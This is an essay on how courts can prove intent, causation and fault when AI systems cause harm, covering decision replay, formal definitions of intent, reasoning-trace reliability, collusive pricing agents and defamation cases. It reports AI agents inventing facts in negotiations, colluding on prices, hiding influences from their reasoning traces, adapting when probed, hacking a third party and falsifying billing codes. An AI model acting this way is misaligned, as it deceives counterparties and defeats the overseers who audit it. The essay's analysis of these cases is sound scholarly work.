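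Herbosch doubts that AI needs a new system of liability and thinks existing law can cope if courts make targeted changes, mainly for very complex systems and for systems that benefit many people other than their buyers. The reason for caution with the second group is that a maker that pays for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefit may sell too few. Herbosch suggests that courts classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants a great deal, because a maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, and claimants don't have to prove that the danger was foreseeable.

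A manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, is normally a departure from the maker's own design. Flawed training data fits that definition well if a carmaker specified 50,000 night-time images and a supplier delivered 5,000, or if workers labelled pedestrians as lamp posts. If the maker got the data it asked for but asked for too little, it made a bad design choice, and the claimant would normally still have to show that the danger was foreseeable.

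### When the harm really is new

For a product with one job, such as a driving aid or a companion chatbot, foreseeability can be proved, though it may be difficult. The kinds of harm are familiar, and the evidence is in accident investigations, safety reports and the company's files, although it may take effort to get. According to Rane, Tesla long maintained that it didn't have the data that would show the cause of the *Benavides* crash, until a forensic expert hired by the claimants recovered it.

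Foreseeability becomes unprovable when the danger was subtle, nobody tested for it, and the product no longer exists in the form that caused the injury. If a kitchen robot starts a fire by leaving a cloth on a hob ring, an expert could run its software 10,000 times to find out what a proper test would have shown. But if the maker has replaced the model since the fire and kept no copy, neither side can establish how often the old one made that mistake. Companies that update their models every few weeks may unintentionally put many claimants in this position.

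A harm can also be unforeseeable, most plausibly when a general-purpose agent chooses its own way of completing a task and causes a kind of harm that nobody had described before. But that kind of harm can't remain unforeseeable for long. The developer of the first agent to break into a stranger's computers might have argued that no reasonable maker would have expected it, though researchers had been warning of such behaviour for years. After OpenAI's agents hacked a third party in 2026, no developer could make that argument about the next break-in.

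An unforeseeable harm becomes foreseeable as soon as someone reports it, whereas the kettle sellers will still have no agreement however many times the same thing happens. But the report comes too late for the first victim, who bears the loss under the Restatement's test. The EU's Product Liability Directive gives makers a similar defence for undiscoverable defects, but they have to prove it. In Florida the first victim might still win under the consumer test if the agent was doing an ordinary job, because the maker only had to foresee how people would use the product.

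## Whether logs and reasoning records can supply the missing proof

AI systems usually leave records and can be rerun, which is a good reason to doubt that AI makes facts unprovable at all. People forget, lie and die, and they never write down most of their reasons. The instructions an AI agent receives, the data it reads and the actions it takes usually go into a log, and developers keep old versions. Glad expects these records to make cartels easier to catch. An expert can also run the program again with one fact changed. With a copy of the old kitchen robot's software, an expert could have put it through the same evening's cooking 10,000 times, which a court cannot do with a forgetful cook. If such reruns usually work, most of the elements Bathaee thought unprovable are only difficult to prove, and courts mainly need companies to keep their files.

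### Running a decision again

Suppose a bank's AI agent refuses a loan to a woman named Nadia, who suspects that it marked her down for her postcode. The agent had fetched her credit report, written a short summary of her finances and then refused. An expert could test her suspicion in four steps:

1. The expert recovers the exact version of the model, the bank's instructions and everything in Nadia's file at the moment of the decision.
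2. The expert runs the decision 200 times on the unchanged file. Language models choose partly at random among likely next words, so the answers vary. The agent refuses 164 times, or 82 per cent.
3. The expert replaces the postcode with one from a richer district, leaves the rest of the file alone, and runs it another 200 times. The agent refuses 62 times, or 31 per cent.
4. The expert compares the two rates. They differ by 51 percentage points, give or take about 8 for chance.

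About 82 in every 100 runs on Nadia's real file end in refusal, but only 31 would with the other postcode. At least 51 of the 82 refusals, or 62 per cent, therefore depended on the postcode. That is enough for an ordinary civil case, so Nadia can probably prove that her postcode made the difference, even though nobody can explain the network.

Engineers already use this method to find out why agents fail. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds the history of a task fixed, edits only what the model sees at one step, and compares many samples, because rerunning the whole task can give different results for unrelated reasons. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and lets the agent continue, so that any later difference comes from the missing document.

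The agent may have gone wrong before the refusal, perhaps by calling Nadia's circumstances "unstable" in its summary. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes one step of a logged run, reruns the agent from that point and measures how the outcomes change. Shah warns that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one where the agent decided on it. Asking another language model to identify the responsible step is no substitute, since the best such attempts succeed about 14 per cent of the time on a standard test.

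Replay undermines one of Bathaee's main examples. An investor who wants to know whether the bank's valuation system gave any weight to floor area can have an expert change the floor area and see whether the valuation changes. Few systems that an expert can rerun are strong black boxes in Bathaee's sense. If the bank kept the model, the weight given to floor area is difficult but not impossible to prove.

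The method has limits even with perfect records. If the other postcode had reduced refusals only to 60 per cent, the postcode would have made the difference in somewhere between 27 and 49 per cent of the refusals. Nadia would lose, although her postcode plainly counted against her, unless the court awards damages in proportion to the probability. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct the run in dispute. A language model can pick each word by adding random numbers to its scores for the possible words. An expert who has the original random numbers can reuse them with the altered file to see what the agent would have done on that occasion. But a bank that rents its model from an AI company seldom has those numbers.

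Changing only one fact is also difficult, because Nadia's employer and old school may reveal her district, as her postcode does. If the expert changes only the postcode, the agent may still penalise her for her district, and the test will then wrongly clear the bank. If the expert changes all three, the bank will object that the new file describes a different applicant.

The most common obstacle may be that the records no longer exist. The AI company may have retired the model, and testing its successor reveals little about how the old one behaved. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on legal evidence, warns that the traces agents leave fall under two sets of retention periods and rarely appear on the charts lawyers use to list who holds which records. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but lawmakers have postponed that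 duty for credit scoring systems until December 2027. An applicant who sues a year after being refused credit may find that neither the logs nor the model is still available.

### Testing for a purpose

Nadia has to show only that a fact affected a decision, but a spoofing claim depends on the purpose of the orders, and the exchange's records can look the same whatever that purpose was. Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that an expert could check by replaying the decision. These define intention by how an agent's choice depends on its results, without reference to minds or feelings.

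Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a version that is easier to apply. An agent that did *a* intended to cause the outcome *o* if guaranteeing that some other action *b* also caused *o* would make *b* "just as good for the agent":

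value of *b* with *o* guaranteed ≥ value of *a*

Suppose a program seeking profit acted like the trader who wanted 500 shares at $10.00 and placed a large sell order to push the price down to $9.98. Buying at the lower price saves $10, and placing and cancelling the large order costs, say, $2 in fees, so this strategy, *a*, is worth $8. The alternative, *b*, is to buy the shares without placing the large order, which saves nothing. If the price were certain to fall to $9.98 anyway, *b* would be worth $10, more than *a*, so the program intended the price to fall.

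Suppose another investor panicked and sold at a loss. If that loss were guaranteed, *b* would be worth nothing, so the loss was a side effect. The fund manager who really wanted to sell 20,000 shares did not intend the fall either, because a guaranteed fall would give the manager no reason to keep the shares. The definition therefore distinguishes this manager from a trader with identical records who did intend the fall.

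The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb where two people are having lunch. He wants both dead and would plant it to kill either one. Guaranteeing either death alone would still leave him a reason to plant the bomb, so the simple test implies that he intended neither. Both papers therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason for acting.

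An expert rarely knows how much a trained program values each outcome. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test does not require this knowledge, because it fixes the outcome and observes what the agent does. For the trading program, the expert would build a simulated market in which the price stays at $9.98 whatever the program does. The price must be fixed because the program might otherwise place the large order to push it lower still. If the program stops placing the order in this market, its purpose was to lower the price.

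Ward and colleagues apply the test to a program that other researchers had trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and kept going right. It had never intended to get the coin, although its designers wanted it to.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, and one result shows how it can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the remark, by naming the explosive, may have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the text or how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Nadia's expert faces the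 same risk, since altering one line in a loan file can also change how the model interprets the rest of the file.

Criminal law often treats a side effect as intended if the person knew it was almost certain, a rule called *oblique intent*. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, includes this rule in a set of definitions drawn from law, and a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds it to definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Ashton would also let a court infer that an agent aimed at a result it foresaw if the agent could have chosen an action less likely to cause that result. Juries reason in roughly this way about someone who fires a gun at another person's head. But the narrow definition is the useful one for market manipulation, because both extensions would treat the honest fund manager,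 who knew that a large sale would lower the price and could have sold nothing, as intending to lower it.

Whichever definition of intent a court used, the experts could still disagree about how to describe the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss someone who diverts a runaway trolley towards a man whose body will stop it before it kills five others. The person intended the death if the collision and the death count as one event, but intended the collision and not the death if they count as separate events. Each side in a lawsuit would choose the description that helped it.

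### Persistence as evidence of purpose

Courts often treat persistence despite obstacles as evidence of a person's purpose. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents' behavior supports the same inference. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system despite missing software, permission errors, a network conflict and a corrupted settings file. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a command that had failed, and it succeeded more often when it faced all four obstacles than when it faced mild ones, because the four together forced it to abandon its approach and start again.

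In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times without a script. One had instructions to keep costs low and obtain the source code, and the other had instructions to earn as much as possible and protect its intellectual property. Every session ended in a deal, and the agents repeatedly invented facts, such as budget limits that were not in their instructions.

Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran both experiments and made the first assessment of the results, with little human steering. Nay also has a commercial interest, because his company sells legal infrastructure for AI agents. Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming "intentional" from a legal perspective* reports the company's own "intentionality scores", which rose from 7.39 for a Claude model from March 2024 to 9.48 for one from February 2026.

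The negotiations matter more than the web server experiment, which proves little about intent because the agent kept to a goal its user had set. Suppose the buyer's agent says it cannot spend more than $50,000, but its instructions contain no limit. The log proves the statement was false. An expert could then rerun the negotiation with a seller who offers the lowest price whatever the buyer's agent says. If the agent stops mentioning a limit, it had invented the limit to lower the price. The seller would have better evidence of a deliberate falsehood than most people have against a human negotiator. But the same log would show that the buyer never asked for a lie, which would help the buyer deny any intent to deceive.

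Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional:

- how far the system chooses its own strategies without human control
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its design invites people to rely on it
- whether its behaviour is too opaque to explain or reconstruct
- whether its setting is a risky one, such as finance or contact with children

Only autonomy and persistence are evidence of a purpose. If intent is a fact to prove, opacity weakens the case for it, because a court has less reason to be confident about the purpose of a system that nobody can explain. Counting opacity toward intent makes sense as a policy, since the company that could have kept better records then bears the consequences of poor ones. Gervais and Nay would accept that it is a policy, because they regard intent as a tool for allocating responsibility.

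*Operational Agency* (2026) similarly treats a system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for a guilty mind. In its example, designers rewarded a system for getting around copyright protections. The reward is direct evidence of what the designers wanted, so no stand-in is necessary.

### Reading the reasoning

Nadia's lawyers may not be able to replace this testing with the agent's reasoning trace. *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, by the law professor who writes as profhoffman, divides a log of an agent's reasoning into two records. The first covers what the agent received, what it had authority to do and what it did, and companies have nearly solved the problem of keeping it. The second would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted, and the professor doubts that such a record exists for most current models.

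*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes reasoning traces as incomplete. In an experiment cited in *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), researchers put hints in questions, and models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A trace that omits Nadia's postcode is therefore weak evidence that it did not matter, and replay is the better test.

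Lee and Park asked whether a regulator could catch collusive pricing by reading reasoning traces. They put nine models into the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with two sellers running on the same model for 300 rounds, and scored the written reasoning against the prices in two ways. The first score measures whether the influences an agent wrote about, such as its competitor's price, matched those that statistical tests found in its pricing. The second measures the gap between how competitive or cooperative the text was and how competitive or cooperative the prices were.

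| Model | Collusion index | Match on influences (1 is perfect) | Gap in stance (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Six smaller open models | all below 0 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.23 to 0.46 |

Lee and Park published indexes of 0.98, 0.56 and 0.37 for the first three models, which are higher than those in the table. They set the competitive profit at 0.183 and the monopoly profit at 0.316, but the demand formula for this market gives 0.223 and 0.337. In a version with three sellers, where their benchmarks are about right, the same models scored 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19.

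GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, but still kept them above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 charged the highest prices, and the stance in its text closely matched them. Lee and Park found no significant link between the accuracy of the reasoning and the level of collusion.

But the second score is crude, so a small gap is only modest evidence of candour. It classifies the text by keywords, and it counts a price as neutral if it is close to the competitor's last price, so two sellers who both stay at the monopoly price look neutral.

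An accurate reasoning trace may help a customer suing over high prices no more than a misleading one. Suppose the trace records the reasoning that the competitor would match a price cut, leaving both sellers worse off. The petrol station owners on Martha's Vineyard could have reasoned the same way without breaking the law, so a customer who proved that the trace was accurate would have proved only lawful tacit collusion.

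Lee and Park recommend auditing the prices themselves and probing agents with hypothetical moves by a competitor. They warn that a price audit may not show which agent was responsible, and that an agent that detects a probe may adapt its reasoning.

### Facts that no record can add

Probing the kettle sellers' programs could show why they keep prices high, which a price history may not reveal. They may have learned that a cut provokes retaliation, or they may never have discovered that a cut could be profitable. The expert can fix the other shop's price at £40, whatever the program does. A cut would then be profitable, because the other shop could not retaliate. If the program now cuts its price, it had been charging £40 to stop the other shop from cutting, and on Ward and colleagues' definition it intended the other shop's price to stay high. If it stays at £40, it had probably never learned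 that a cut could be profitable.

Suppose both programs cut their prices in the test. The expert then has better proof that each program intended the other's price to stay high than anyone could obtain about two shopkeepers. The customer still loses under *Flat Glass* because there is no agreement. On Sethi's theory of tacit agreement, however, the same result would go a long way towards winning the case.

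Replay could also help the illustrator who wants to claim the lighthouse on her poster. She could run her final prompt 100 times, changing only the random starting noise. If 97 of the pictures have a rough sea and 12 have stripes on the lighthouse, the prompt probably accounts for the sea but not the stripes. These counts would measure her control better than the number of prompts she typed. The method cannot help Thaler, because a complete record of the Creativity Machine would only confirm what he told the Copyright Office, that the machine made the picture on its own.

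Account records might help the furniture company with some of its 10,000 catalogue drawings and hurt it with others. If the freelancers' image-generator accounts still existed, the company could match many of the drawings to the prompts and files behind them. Some would be a freelancer's own sketches that a program had only cleaned up, and the company could prove human authorship of those. It would also find drawings generated entirely from a one-line prompt, and would lose any claim to them that it had been able to make only because the records were missing.

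## Attributing an AI system's conduct to people

Better records can't prove an intent that nobody had or an agreement that nobody made. A court could still hold someone responsible as if the intent or agreement had existed. The law already does this for companies, which have no minds and act only through people, and several scholars want to do the same for AI systems. Under their proposals, courts would still require a legal element such as intent, but would look for it in the people or companies behind the program.

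### Employers and corporations

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called *respondeat superior*. Bathaee cites William Blackstone's eighteenth-century example of a tavern servant who sells a customer bad wine that makes him ill. The master never told the servant to sell wine to that customer, but he is liable because he gave a general order to sell wine. Early judges hesitated to hold masters liable for harm that servants did on purpose, because the master might not have shared that purpose. Courts now hold the employer liable even for deliberate harm if the employee meant at least partly to serve the employer's business. An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising someone.

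American courts apply much the same rule when a corporation is accused of a crime. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Courts are more reluctant to add employees' intentions together. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) quotes a 2009 ruling that a corporation's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees."

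This doctrine of collective knowledge only partly solves the problem of retail trading agents, where the customer, the broker and the developer may each know part of the truth. If one company filled all three roles, a court could combine what its engineers, brokers and compliance staff knew, but the doctrine does not combine the knowledge of separate parties.

All these rules also start with a human who knew or intended something. If a clerk in the kettle shop phones the rival shop and fixes the price, the clerk's agreement becomes the shop's. If a program does something similar, it may have no state of mind to attribute to the owner. *Operational Agency* adds that a program can't be an agent in the legal sense, because agency requires both sides to consent.

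In criminal law, someone who commits a crime through an innocent intermediary, such as by tricking a courier into delivering poison, is as guilty as if he had done it himself. This rule covers a trader who orders a program to spoof the market, but not one whose program does so unexpectedly, because the second trader had no guilty mind.

Attribution would work better if courts accepted that a program can intend something. According to *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, an intention is arguably a plan or disposition to pursue an end, which a program could have without feeling anything. An expert could look for such a plan or disposition with tests like those of Ward and colleagues. A court would then need one rule that treats it as intent, and another that attributes the program's intent to its owner.

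### Presumed intent and reasonable care

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, which avoids the question of whether programs have minds. Where the law requires a person to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain or deploy a program would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Stricter duties would stay as they are, so a firm that manages clients' money with AI would still owe those clients the highest care.

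Both rules rest on the principle that people should not owe less care because they have replaced a human agent with an AI one. If a program makes a contract, for example, its owner can't object that she didn't know what it was doing. The same principle would settle the harder pricing case, in which one shop's program proposes £40 in a message and the other's accepts, by treating the owners as having agreed to £40. It would not help a customer of kettle sellers whose programs never communicated, because an intention, whether presumed or proved, is not an agreement.

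Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening his messages were. The Court reasoned that people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of a mistaken prosecution. Ayres and Balkin reply that programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear.

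A company liable for every careless falsehood its chatbot produces about a politician could make the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians, and readers would lose true information too. Ayres and Balkin answer that First Amendment protection is generally the same whether a court considers speakers or listeners, and that nobody excuses a malicious speaker because the audience wanted to listen. They are right about malice, but listeners have more to lose from a negligence rule, because it also penalises honest mistakes.

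The same reasoning leads them to treat copyright differently. A language model can't infringe wilfully or encourage infringement, so they would ask whether the company took reasonable precautions. A company could claim fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, only if it had installed filters against long copied passages and responded to copyright owners' removal requests. GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, already has an option to block suggestions that match public code. A court could check for such filters without investigating anyone's state of mind. However, the Supreme Court later required intent for contributory infringement in *Cox*, so a negligence rule for that kind of claim would need an act of Congress.

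### The radio host and the chatbot

Ayres and Balkin's other example is defamation, which means harming someone's reputation with a false statement. A public figure who sues in the United States must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would treat the model as a product rather than compare it to a careless journalist, and ask whether its makers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model, filtering its output and warning users. The user would be responsible for checking a damaging claim before publishing it.

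A Georgia court has since decided such a case. In 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, which supports gun rights. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him on three grounds.

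Two of the grounds for ruling against Walters had little to do with AI. Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl had seen warnings about invented answers and established within 90 minutes that this answer was invented. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no loss.

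The third ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program it knew would sometimes invent facts. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error however hard it had tried to prevent them. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not challenge an expert's statement that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that his failure to prove negligence also defeated his claim of actual malice, which is harder to prove.

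So a claimant can lose even under an objective standard, because they still have to show what reasonable care would have involved. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with product design might have helped Walters do so. The foundation filed its lawsuit after the period that ChatGPT's information covered, so an expert could have argued that a better-designed program would have declined to summarise the lawsuit. Walters would still have lost on the other two grounds.

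Goldman worries that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. He also reads the ruling to imply that any company that takes steps against invented answers lacks actual malice. That rule would go too far, because a company may work hard to reduce errors in general and still ignore a letter from a man whom its chatbot keeps calling a thief. Once an employee has read the letter, a particular person knows about the falsehood, and a court can apply the ordinary rules for companies.

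Later claimants may fare better than Walters. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine American claims over AI output by June 2026. The two newest allege that an AI system overstated accusations made in real documents, which a court can check by comparing the output with the documents. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google proceed to discovery, as Wulfsohn reported in *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (2026).

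Starbuck also has a theory for proving actual malice that Calvert (2026) calls "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. It relies on what a chatbot allegedly output about its maker. A chatbot's output about its maker's motives would be weak evidence here, since Starbuck's own complaint is that Google's AI makes things up. Discovery could produce better evidence, such as internal emails about complaints.

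### A sliding scale on the trading floor

Bathaee would vary the standard according to how closely people supervise an AI system and whether they can work out how it reaches its decisions.

| | People can follow the system's decisions | The system is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| **Close supervision** | Courts apply the ordinary tests of intent and causation | Relying on the system without understanding it is evidence about intent and foreseeability |
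| **Little supervision** | Courts relax those tests and ask whether the user took reasonable care | The user bears the risk, including effects that nobody intended or foresaw |

Suppose a firm's program has learned to trade like a spoofer, and a trader called Priya approves every order. In a month she approves 300 large sell orders, and the program cancels 296 of them just after a small purchase goes through. Priya's state of mind can decide this case. Bathaee suggests that such a trader may be *wilfully blind*, which requires her to believe that wrongdoing is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Switching off the cancellation alerts would be such a step, and because Priya is an employee, her knowledge would count as the firm's.

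At the second firm, nobody approves orders, and the program's only instruction is to make money. Under existing law, defrauded investors would probably lose because no person had scienter. Under Bathaee's approach, the result depends on whether the firm can follow the program's decisions. If it can, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable care in testing, monitoring and constraining the program. A limit on cancelling large orders, for example, might have prevented the harm cheaply. If the program is a black box, the court asks only whether it was reasonable to let it trade on its own.

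Bathaee goes further for programs in highly interconnected markets, where an error can spread losses widely. He would hold the user liable for whatever the program does, which he concedes amounts to strict liability. The second firm would probably have to pay however careful it had been. This is hard to reconcile with his argument against blanket strict liability, that a company can't take precautions or buy suitable insurance against harm it can't predict.

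Scienter gives firms a reason not to audit their programs. The scale would remove that reason by making neglect a basis for liability, but it would also reward superficial supervision. If Priya approves 2,000 orders a day without reading them, the firm can claim to be in the top row, where investors must prove intent. Courts could prevent this by counting how often she rejects an order, much as the court in the SCHUFA case looked at how often banks departed from a credit score.

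A more basic objection to Bathaee's scheme is that it would let negligence substitute for fraud. The Supreme Court refused to allow that under Section 10(b) in *Hochfelder*, and Bathaee accepts that lawmakers would have to revise a wide range of laws. The scheme would also treat similar conduct differently, since a human trader who carelessly gives the market a misleading signal commits no fraud, but a firm whose program did the same could be liable as if it had committed fraud.

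Ayres and Balkin's presumption would cause more trouble here than Bathaee's scale because, like the rule on oblique intent, it would treat an honest fund's large sale as an attempt to push the price down. The SEC's rule on trading controls, under which Knight Capital paid its penalty, avoids this problem by penalizing poor controls without treating them as fraud.

### Dividing responsibility among several parties

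One company may train a model, a second adapt it, and a third offer it to customers. Ayres and Balkin would make each party's duty depend on its role, but they don't explain how a court should compare the roles. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph in which each person, company and AI system is a point, with arrows showing which ones influenced others. A court would label each arrow heavy, moderate or light based on evidence of the goal someone gave the system, the harm that the system's predictions or logs made foreseeable, and the quality of its safeguards.

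They illustrate this with a user who asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other programs that copy large amounts of protected material. The developer's arrow would be heavy if the developer had rewarded CreatorBot mainly for gathering data quickly, its logs contained warnings about probable infringement, and its only safeguard was a list of pirate sites that was easy to get around. The user's arrow would be light if the request was innocent, and heavy if the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

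The graph helps organise evidence from a long chain of events, and it can show a jury that "the AI did it" leaves out several human decisions. It doesn't make the weights objective, because Mukherjee and Chang leave them to the jury, and each side's expert could draw the same arrows with different weights. They also accept that nobody is at fault for a truly unforeseeable act, which leaves the loss with the victim.

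Sharing responsibility works for negligence, as when the jury in *Benavides* divided the blame between the driver and Tesla, but it doesn't establish scienter. Suppose a retail customer's AI agent manipulates a share price after the customer gave it a vague goal, the broker failed to monitor it, and the developer tested it too little. If carelessness were enough for liability, three moderate arrows in the graph might justify dividing the damages three ways, but the carelessness of three parties doesn't show that any of them meant to deceive. For the kettle sellers, the graph would show two owners and two programs, with the shops connected only through their public prices.

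### Agents designed to obey the law

Most of these proposals assign liability after something has gone wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead require certain AI agents to be law-following by design, starting with government work, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. They would give the agents legal duties but not rights or legal personhood. They argue by analogy that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, if a knife could recognise a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

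People would still be responsible. The law could impose duties on those who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent, such as a developer's duty to take reasonable care that its agents obey the law. An agent would have to pass a test before anyone deployed it for high-stakes uses. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that suing afterwards is enough, because illegal conduct may be hard to detect, its effects may be hard to trace, and the company may be unable to pay.

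They suggest several ways to deal with rules that depend on a state of mind. A court might treat an agent as knowing whatever information it received for the task, or infer its intent from its instructions and reasoning trace. The law could also drop the mental element for AI agents. For example, an agent would break a rule against deceptive business practices if it made a false statement that a reasonable person with the same information would have expected to cause harm.

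Designing an AI agent to follow the law can be easier than proving that it broke the law. In spoofing, for example, an outsider may struggle to show that a trader planned to cancel an order, but a developer could train an agent never to place orders that it plans to cancel, and test whether it complies. This approach does much less about the kettle sellers, because their programs break no law by declining to cut prices. Versions that followed the law perfectly could also settle at £40.

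### Guilt without a guilty mind

Criminal liability is harder to attribute to people than liability for damages. Peterson and Nolette imagine a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to prepare its bills for the federal government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise income and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts assigning false billing codes. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital knows that the codes are false.

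In O'Keefe and colleagues' second example, a trading firm tells its agent to obey securities law, but the agent has learned from an edition of the federal code that predates the 2010 ban on spoofing. It concludes that spoofing is legal and does it repeatedly. Prosecutors would again struggle to find a guilty person. The example also shows how an agent designed to follow the law could still break it, although they expect capable agents to look up changes in the law.

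A prosecutor could not simply attribute the agent's conduct to a manager. According to Peterson and Nolette, American courts generally hold that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, forbids serious punishment without some personal blame. The hospital is only slightly easier to convict, since courts look for an employee with the wrongful intent. If courts treated the agent as an employee, prosecutors would still have to prove what it intended, which Peterson and Nolette think may be impossible because the system is opaque. Replaying its decisions could sometimes provide the evidence, so the greater obstacle is that the law doesn't recognise the agent as capable of having a guilty mind.

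They expect prosecutors to turn to civil claims, where carelessness is often enough and some statutes allow double or triple damages. In the hospital example, the obvious civil statute is the False Claims Act, which covers false bills to the government but requires at least reckless disregard of the truth. A hospital that had never checked a sample of the agent's bills might meet that standard, but one that had made reasonable checks and missed the fraud would not.

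Legislatures could reduce the mental element of some crimes to negligence or remove it. Under American food and drug law, a responsible company officer can already be guilty of a misdemeanour without having intended or known of the violation. Peterson and Nolette suggest extending this rule to companies that use AI agents. But an Iowa court they cite would allow criminal liability for another's act only if the penalty was slight, the conviction carried no damaging stigma, and the defendant had at least been negligent. Under such a law, the hospital's billing manager might be fined for failing to check the agent's work, but a prosecutor who wanted a ten-year sentence would still have to prove that someone knew about the false codes.

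## Presuming the fact that cannot be proved

Most of the attribution proposals still require a victim to prove that somebody was careless or knew something. A court can instead keep the element but shift the burden of proof. The victim proves an easier fact, the court *presumes* the harder one from it, and the defendant loses unless they disprove it. Courts did this in cases involving barrels, shotguns and pills long before anyone sued over AI.

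### Barrels, shotguns and pills

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street, who could not say what had gone wrong upstairs. The English court held that barrels don't fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the flour dealer had to show that his staff had taken care. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The dealer's carelessness was difficult to prove because the evidence existed but only his staff had it. Many American courts now apply the rule more weakly, letting a jury infer carelessness without requiring it to.

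The rule depends on common experience of how accidents happen, and people have little such experience with AI. A kitchen robot might leave a cloth on a hot ring a few times in 10,000 jobs even if its maker trained it carefully, so a fire is poor evidence of carelessness.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at the same quail, and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. Both had been careless to shoot in his direction, but no one could prove whose gun the pellet came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. The court chose to make a careless hunter pay for an injury he might not have caused rather than leave the victim with nothing.

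*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, which caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken decades earlier. The same court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. If a company with 30 per cent of the market caused 300 of 1,000 injuries, it would pay 30 per cent of each of the 1,000 claims. Its total payments would roughly match the harm it had caused, even though no court could identify which 300 injuries it was responsible for.

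### The EU's new rules for defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, extends this technique to AI. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026). Software counts as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. An older product can come under the directive if an update, or the system's own continued learning, changes it substantially.

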